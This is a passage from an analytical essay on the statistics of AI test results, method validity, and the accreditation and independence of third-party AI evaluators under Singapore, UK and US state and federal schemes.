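where B is the variance between prompts, because some are harder than others, and W the variance between runs of the same prompt. Suppose a chatbot succeeds 80% of the time on 200 prompts run five times each, with B = 0.10 and W = 0.06. The standard error is about 2.4 percentage points. A laboratory that treated the 1,000 answers as independent would report about 1.3 points. More runs hardly help, since even an unlimited number would leave 2.2 points. The remedy is more prompts, provided that they represent what users will ask.

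Grading also adds error to a test result. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, gives guidance on automated evaluations, in which another language model often grades the answers. If that grader misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, a chatbot that is right 80% of the time will score 77% on average. Adding more prompts would not remove this bias. The laboratory would have to check the grader against human judgement and repeat the check whenever the grader changed.

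The item under test also changes. The requirement that a report apply only to the item tested still applies in principle, but a laboratory may be unable to keep a copy of a model that runs on the developer's computers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a paper on licensed outside bodies that check AI systems, argues that every updated version of a language model needs review and reassessment. A short repeat test after small updates and a full test after large ones might be affordable, but someone would have to define which updates count as small.

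The ban on overlap has no close equivalent in a toy-testing laboratory, because a toy cannot be trained on its lead test. Only the developer can search the training data, and Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers limit what outside evaluators may see. Even a full search could miss translated or reworded test questions. Some benchmark makers publish practice prompts and keep the scoring prompts hidden. This reduces the problem, but outsiders cannot check the hidden prompts for mistakes, and a developer who hosts the model can still see them when the laboratory sends them in.

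### Whether the test measures the right thing

Even if these problems were solved, and ten laboratories gave the same chatbot the same medical exam and all reported 92%, their agreement would show only that they had applied the method consistently. The chatbot might still give unsafe advice to a frightened parent who leaves out half the symptoms. For Kalkar and colleagues, the central problem of method validity is that an evaluator can properly apply a method that does not support the intended claim.

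One proposal is to base a method's credibility on evidence of what it can assess, under which conditions and with what limits, and not only on its origin, wide use or professional acceptance. This requirement is awkward for ISO, whose documents rest on expert consensus. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory only has to verify that it can perform a standard method properly, so responsibility for the method's validity falls largely on whoever wrote the standard. TS 4213 does not settle whether a test is valid, because it leaves the choice of task and metric to the evaluator.

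Kalkar and colleagues point to fields that examine the methods themselves. Forensic scientists have carried out "scientific foundation reviews", which assess the empirical support for a technique and the conditions that affect it. In drug testing, US Food and Drug Administration guidance calls for data showing that an analytical procedure suits its purpose. The US nuclear regulator's guidance on computer models of reactor accidents includes comparing the models' predictions with experiments.

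The comparison supports the argument, but it also shows why tests of AI are harder to validate. A drug chemist can prepare a sample of known strength, and a forensic examiner can practise on fingerprints whose owner is known. A developer of fraud detection software can often wait to see which payments turn out to be fraudulent. For a claim such as "this model will not help anyone build a weapon", there may be no known answer to check the test against, and it would be unacceptable to wait for someone to build a weapon to find out.

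Supporters of standardisation can reply that no field began with finished methods. Kalkar and colleagues themselves propose phasing in the requirements. A standards body would separate the criteria that evaluators can already measure well enough from those that lack a reliable method. It would set minimum rules for evaluation design, approved methods, reporting and the treatment of uncertainty, and add obligations as methods mature. Evaluators would have to disclose when no sufficiently reliable method exists for a question. Research bodies or measurement institutes would run the validation studies.

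This seems right for claims with checkable outcomes, and waiting for every method to mature would leave buyers with figures they can't compare, as they have now. But buyers may treat the easy tests as a full assessment. A buyer who sees five passes may not notice the disclosure on a sixth line that nobody knows how to test for deception, so it would need to be as prominent as the scores.

Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, offer a partial remedy. Their procedure starts by turning a business need into a numerical limit. For credit card fraud software, it was that the system should catch at least 98% of actual frauds. For a program that estimates free deck space on oil platforms from photographs, at least 70% of the estimates had to fall within a range that an expert had worked out by hand for each image. The evaluators then draw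 a test sample in proportion to the kinds of cases found in practice, with help from a domain expert. Next, they resample it 1,000 times, a technique known as bootstrapping, to obtain a 95% confidence interval. Finally, they calculate a capability index, which for a minimum requirement is

(mean − limit) / (mean − lower end of the interval).

With a mean of 89%, an interval from 87% to 91% and a limit of 85%, the index is 4/2 = 2. A value below 1 is unacceptable, and a value above 2 counts as excellent. The index exceeds 1 exactly when the lower end of the interval is above the limit, so it works much like the strict decision rule for the image classifier with 96% accuracy. With the usual approximation for the interval, that classifier would score about 0.6 against its 95% limit when tested on 500 items, and about 1.8 with the same accuracy on 5,000 items. The larger test raises the index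 without any improvement in the classifier, so a high index can partly reflect the number of items tested.

The first two steps bear on validity because they tie the test to a stated need and to the cases found in use, but the index cannot reveal a wrong label or a badly chosen requirement. If the fraud labels omit thefts that no cardholder noticed, the software can miss them all and still pass with an excellent index. Albertini and colleagues applied the procedure to both systems and interviewed four practitioners, who found it suitable and were broadly willing to accept it. To find out whether a high index predicts good performance, someone would have to follow the systems after deployment and count their errors.

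## Accrediting the third parties that evaluate AI

A vendor of fraud-detection software can show a bank a capability index of 2, but the bank still has to trust whoever drew the sample and checked the labels. Few buyers can judge that work. A hospital manager comparing two testing firms may even think the careless one is better, because it is cheaper and finds fewer problems. Singapore launched a scheme to accredit AI testers for a similar reason. Its organisers said in May 2026 that capable firms are hard to identify because there is no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm (Singapore Economic Development Board, 2026).

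Accreditation would let one expert body examine each tester on behalf of every buyer. It should also stay useful for longer than a test report on one model, because a tester who can design a sound test, spot leaked data and admit when the evidence is too thin will still have those skills after the developer replaces the model. Careful testers would benefit too, since rivals who skip steps can undercut them as long as buyers can't tell the difference. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN makes this last point about auditors in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026).

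Developers now choose and pay their own evaluators, which further strengthens the case for accreditation. According to Kalkar and colleagues, outside evaluation of the most advanced models happens mainly when the developer invites or commissions it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic brought in the consultancy Accenture to build an evaluation practice. Tensions over publishing the findings arose within weeks.

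### Accreditation on the model of other industries

The AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of the Singapore government agency IMDA, designed the AI Tester Accreditation Programme for firms that sell technical testing of generative AI applications. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists five criteria:

- technical competence, which assessors check by validating the firm's testing services against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models
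- good standing, including a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore
- financial sustainability
- operational readiness and capacity
- a match between the services the firm advertises and what it can do

The foundation charges no fees because it wants more capable testers to enter the market. Accreditation lasts 12 months, and firms must then apply to renew it. The foundation acknowledges that the mark does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. An assessment does not cover emergent risks, differences in deployment, later updates, or problems that arise when a customer connects the system to other software. The buyer remains responsible for accepting any remaining risk.

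In July 2026 the AI Verify Foundation's page still said the programme was expected to open in the third quarter and named no accredited firms. Six firms had expressed interest by May, including the accountants PwC and the testing company Resaro, according to the foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). Only the programme's decisions on which firms to accredit will show how strict it is.

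The programme differs from accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 in who assesses the firm and what they look for. National accreditation bodies submit to peer evaluation, but the AI Verify Foundation is not Singapore's national accreditation body. Its published criteria include commercial matters that a laboratory assessor would normally ignore, but they do not mention impartiality, measurement uncertainty or proficiency testing. Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion, one of the interested firms, said that accreditation would let testers prove their competence and independence. Accreditation based on the published criteria would be much better evidence of competence than of independence.

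Laboratories accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 to test language models are hard to find. Kalkar and colleagues write that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit AI evaluators exist yet. That seems slightly overstated given Singapore's plans, but an accreditation body must name a test method in a laboratory's scope of accreditation, and the standards committees are still drafting one for chatbots.

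Accreditation bodies have made more progress with machines that contain AI. In June 2025 the US body ANAB expanded the accreditation scope of NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which it accredits as an inspection body under ISO/IEC 17020. The new scope covers factory automation, mobile robots, forklifts and cranes, humanoid robots, autonomous surgery and farm machinery (ANAB, 2025). For each, it lists established safety standards, such as IEC 61508 on the functional safety of electronic systems and ISO 13849 on machinery control systems. Inspectors can use these standards to check whether a forklift stops safely when a sensor fails, but the standards were not written to assess whether a chatbot gives honest advice.

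The NVIDIA case also shows why accreditation and independence need separate checks. The lab inspects how other companies' technology integrates with NVIDIA's own Halos system, so NVIDIA has a commercial interest in those products reaching the market. A company vice president called the result "rigorous, independent evaluation", but accreditation alone does not establish independence, because ISO/IEC 17020 also allows inspection bodies inside companies with a stake in the products.

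### The UK's comparison of three models

The UK government considered whether to accredit firms or to start with the people who work in them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, though third-party firms were a fairly small part of it. The roadmap compared three ways of raising quality. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, explains them and gives the arguments for and against each in its article *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025).

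| Model | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register professionals | Firms can show that their staff are qualified, and people get a clear career path | Few courses exist, and AI changes too fast to fix what a qualification should cover |
| Certify processes, such as a bias audit | Quickly brings some consistency, and international standards could open foreign markets | Costly for small firms, and fixed processes may go out of date |
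| Accredit firms through UKAS | Gives firms a recognised mark of competence and impartiality | Few relevant standards exist, and their scope is limited |

*UK Roadmap Targets Quality, Skills, and Innovation*, a summary by the AI audit firm BABL AI, says the government's roadmap treated professionalising the people who evaluate AI as the most promising near-term measure and left the other two measures for later. The government still thought it might be too early for a regulated professional body. It also had the example of cybersecurity, where the time and cost of certification had put many firms off.

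This order makes sense if the shortage of skilled people is the main problem, because an accreditation body can't assess a firm's competence without experts of its own. However, certifying auditors doesn't change who hires them, so a well-qualified auditor may still soften a report to keep a client.

In its AI assurance roadmap, the UK government committed to a skills framework, an innovation fund and a consortium that would work towards an AI assurance profession. ICAEW put the fund at £11 million, with first applications due in spring 2026. According to BCS, the professional body for computing, the consortium was to produce the foundations of the profession within its first year, including a code of ethics. GOV.UK now labels the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, so any unfinished work depends on a successor. UKAS described its ISO/IEC 42001 work as aligned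 with the roadmap, but this work does not yet give buyers an accredited firm for testing models.

### Independent verification organizations in US law

American legislators have mostly written new rules for evaluators instead of relying on the international accreditation system. Many use the term independent verification organization (IVO) for a licensed or designated outside body that checks AI systems against set criteria. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the group Fathom, promotes a model in which government sets the safety outcomes, licensed bodies compete to verify them, and AI companies opt in to gain a trusted signal and more legal certainty.

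California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, comes closest to accreditation. The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and application rules. Applicants must set out their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider, among other things, whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and take account of misleading reports, poor records and cybersecurity lapses.

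An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems, but including them also lets the companies influence the criteria for their own assessors.

SB 813 does not require anyone to use an IVO. An early version gave developers a strong incentive to do so. If an approved body had certified a model, a court would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces how legislators dropped this presumption. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but does not settle it. Developers therefore have less reason to pay for an evaluation, and a lenient IVO has much less legal protection to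 sell.

Illinois took the opposite approach with SB 315, signed in July, which requires a yearly outside audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws on AI developers. It applies to companies that develop frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) and earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

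McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that an auditor under the Illinois Act may have no financial interest in the developer beyond a fee that does not depend on the result, and must receive the materials it reasonably needs. The Act names no body to decide who is competent to audit. The audit covers compliance with the Act rather than the safety of the model itself. Much of the Act concerns the developer's own published framework for catastrophic risk. In the version printed by the Illinois General Assembly before final passage, this framework must cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deployment and uses third parties to check its safeguards. An auditor could probably pass a developer that faithfully carries out a weak framework, and certifying a management system has the same problem.

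Federal policy is less specific. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. According to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), a Fortune article by the head of the assessment firm Schellman, the accord calls on companies to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check that the controls work. Internal teams are to address any risks identified, and an independent board committee is to oversee the findings and the company's response.

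| Measure | Must developers undergo evaluation? | Who approves the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | Government Operations Agency |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028, for large frontier developers | No body named |
| White House Accord | No, but companies that sign it commit to outside assessments | No body named |

Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), Virginia has ordered a study, and Ohio is considering a voluntary licence, according to Kalkar and colleagues. In Congress, a discussion draft and the FRONTIER AI Act both propose that federally licensed IVOs assess frontier models every six months. California's companion law, AB 1405, adds a public register. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) reports that the law bars unregistered firms from offering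 AI audits.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Official recognition did not keep credit rating agencies honest before the 2008 financial crisis. The US government had designated the agencies, and banks paid them to rate their securities. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Securities built on risky mortgages received top ratings, investors relied on those ratings, and the securities collapsed in value with the housing market. The government's designation, if it had any effect, probably made the bad ratings more persuasive.

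The California and Illinois bans on result-based payment address only part of this problem, because neither law stops a developer from hiring a different auditor the next year. Suppose an auditor charges a developer $2 million a year and hopes to keep the work for five years. The first fee is safe whatever the auditor finds, but a harsh first report could cost it the other $8 million.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them through an industry fee and assign them to audits, so that developers would not choose their own auditors. Garcia and Siegel Singh want a federal body to oversee private auditors because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken agencies' ability to do neutral technical work themselves.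 Because the fee would be opt-in, a developer that feared a bad result could stay out.

Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory and divide up the work:

1. An oversight body decides which IVOs qualify, and for what kind of evaluation, but runs no evaluations itself.
2. Companies pay into a common fund on a sliding scale.
3. A separately governed fund administrator invites qualified IVOs to bid with evaluation plans. A committee checks the plans' technical quality before it compares prices.
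4. The company may object to the chosen IVO because of a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but may not pick a replacement.
5. The IVO receives payment for completing agreed stages of work, with no reward for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

They also want to ban IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, as US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. If a developer withholds information, the IVO could report that the evidence was insufficient, so the developer would not pass by keeping it secret.

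This deals with the $8 million problem better than any enacted law does, but it has drawbacks. Leading laboratories release a new model about every two months on average, and a bidding round for each could take longer than the evaluation. The administrator would sit inside the oversight body, so the separation would be less complete than the diagram of roles shows. One of the precedents is also weaker than it looks, because US companies pay compulsory fees for the board that oversees their financial auditors but still choose and pay the auditors themselves.

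Besides any financial ties, many evaluators share friends, former employers and ideas about AI risk with the staff they assess, because the pool of qualified people is small. Kalkar and colleagues take this concern from *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. The group warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Even a fully independent auditor would not have helped if the law left out the tools that did the harm. In a companion overview, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the group lists eight conditions for effective assessment and says that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend are still notoriously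 hard to build.

### The case for existing audit firms

Building a new profession takes time, and audit firms already exist. Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, argues for drawing on the standards that auditors have developed over decades in financial reporting, cybersecurity and privacy. Desai points out that the White House Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

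Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then reports favourably on the controls. Experienced auditors have rules against this. Desai would require assessors to disclose commercial relationships before the work starts, explain their methods and accept independent quality reviews, with accreditation where appropriate. She also wants assessors to report what they left out, and warns against making the process too expensive for small developers.

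Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and A-LIGN also audits technology companies, so stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring both firms business and keep some competitors out. Their argument may still be right, because auditors know how to trace a claim to evidence and how to refuse a client. But they may not know how models behave under attack, and Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system. She points to a joint offering that combines a traditional audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Such a partnership seems more promising than giving the whole job to either profession.

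### Accrediting before the methods are ready

Accreditation could also do harm if it comes too early. A firm might correctly apply a weak test, pass a chatbot and put an official mark on the report. Buyers who would otherwise have questioned the test might then accept the result. The limits stated on the AI Verify Foundation's page are sensible, but a customer who sees only a logo in a sales brochure will not read them. Kalkar and colleagues fear that a lucrative market could reduce evaluation to checklists. The UK hesitated over accreditation because there were too few standards to base it on.

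Under this proposal, assessors would begin with what they can already verify about an independent verification organization (IVO), such as its technical expertise, knowledge of the field of use and quality management. Use of validated methods would become a condition as they become available. Each designation would cover a defined kind of work, so an IVO approved to evaluate AI tutors in schools could not automatically assess a model's hacking skills. The oversight body would re-examine a random sample of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. An IVO with serious or repeated faults would have new assignments paused and could lose its designation.

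They would also test the evaluators through proficiency testing under ISO/IEC 17043, hidden where feasible among routine cases so that evaluators don't know which ones are tests. An organiser could, for instance, plant 20 known faults in copies of a model and send the copies to several IVOs. This partly solves the problem of missing methods, because the organiser knows the right answers. But an IVO that found 14 of the 20 faults would have a detection rate of 70% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 85%, even if the faults were equally hard to find and independent of one another. Such a test could expose an incompetent evaluator but would not reliably rank the good ones. Planted faults may also be easier to find than those that arise in training.

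A law can easily provide for narrow, staged designation, but revoking a designation may be harder. If only a few IVOs can audit frontier models, suspending one could leave developers unable to meet a yearly audit requirement like the one in Illinois, so the oversight body would be under pressure to overlook that IVO's faults. Kalkar and colleagues propose using part of the common fund for training and grants to new entrants, which might in time make a bad evaluator easier to replace.
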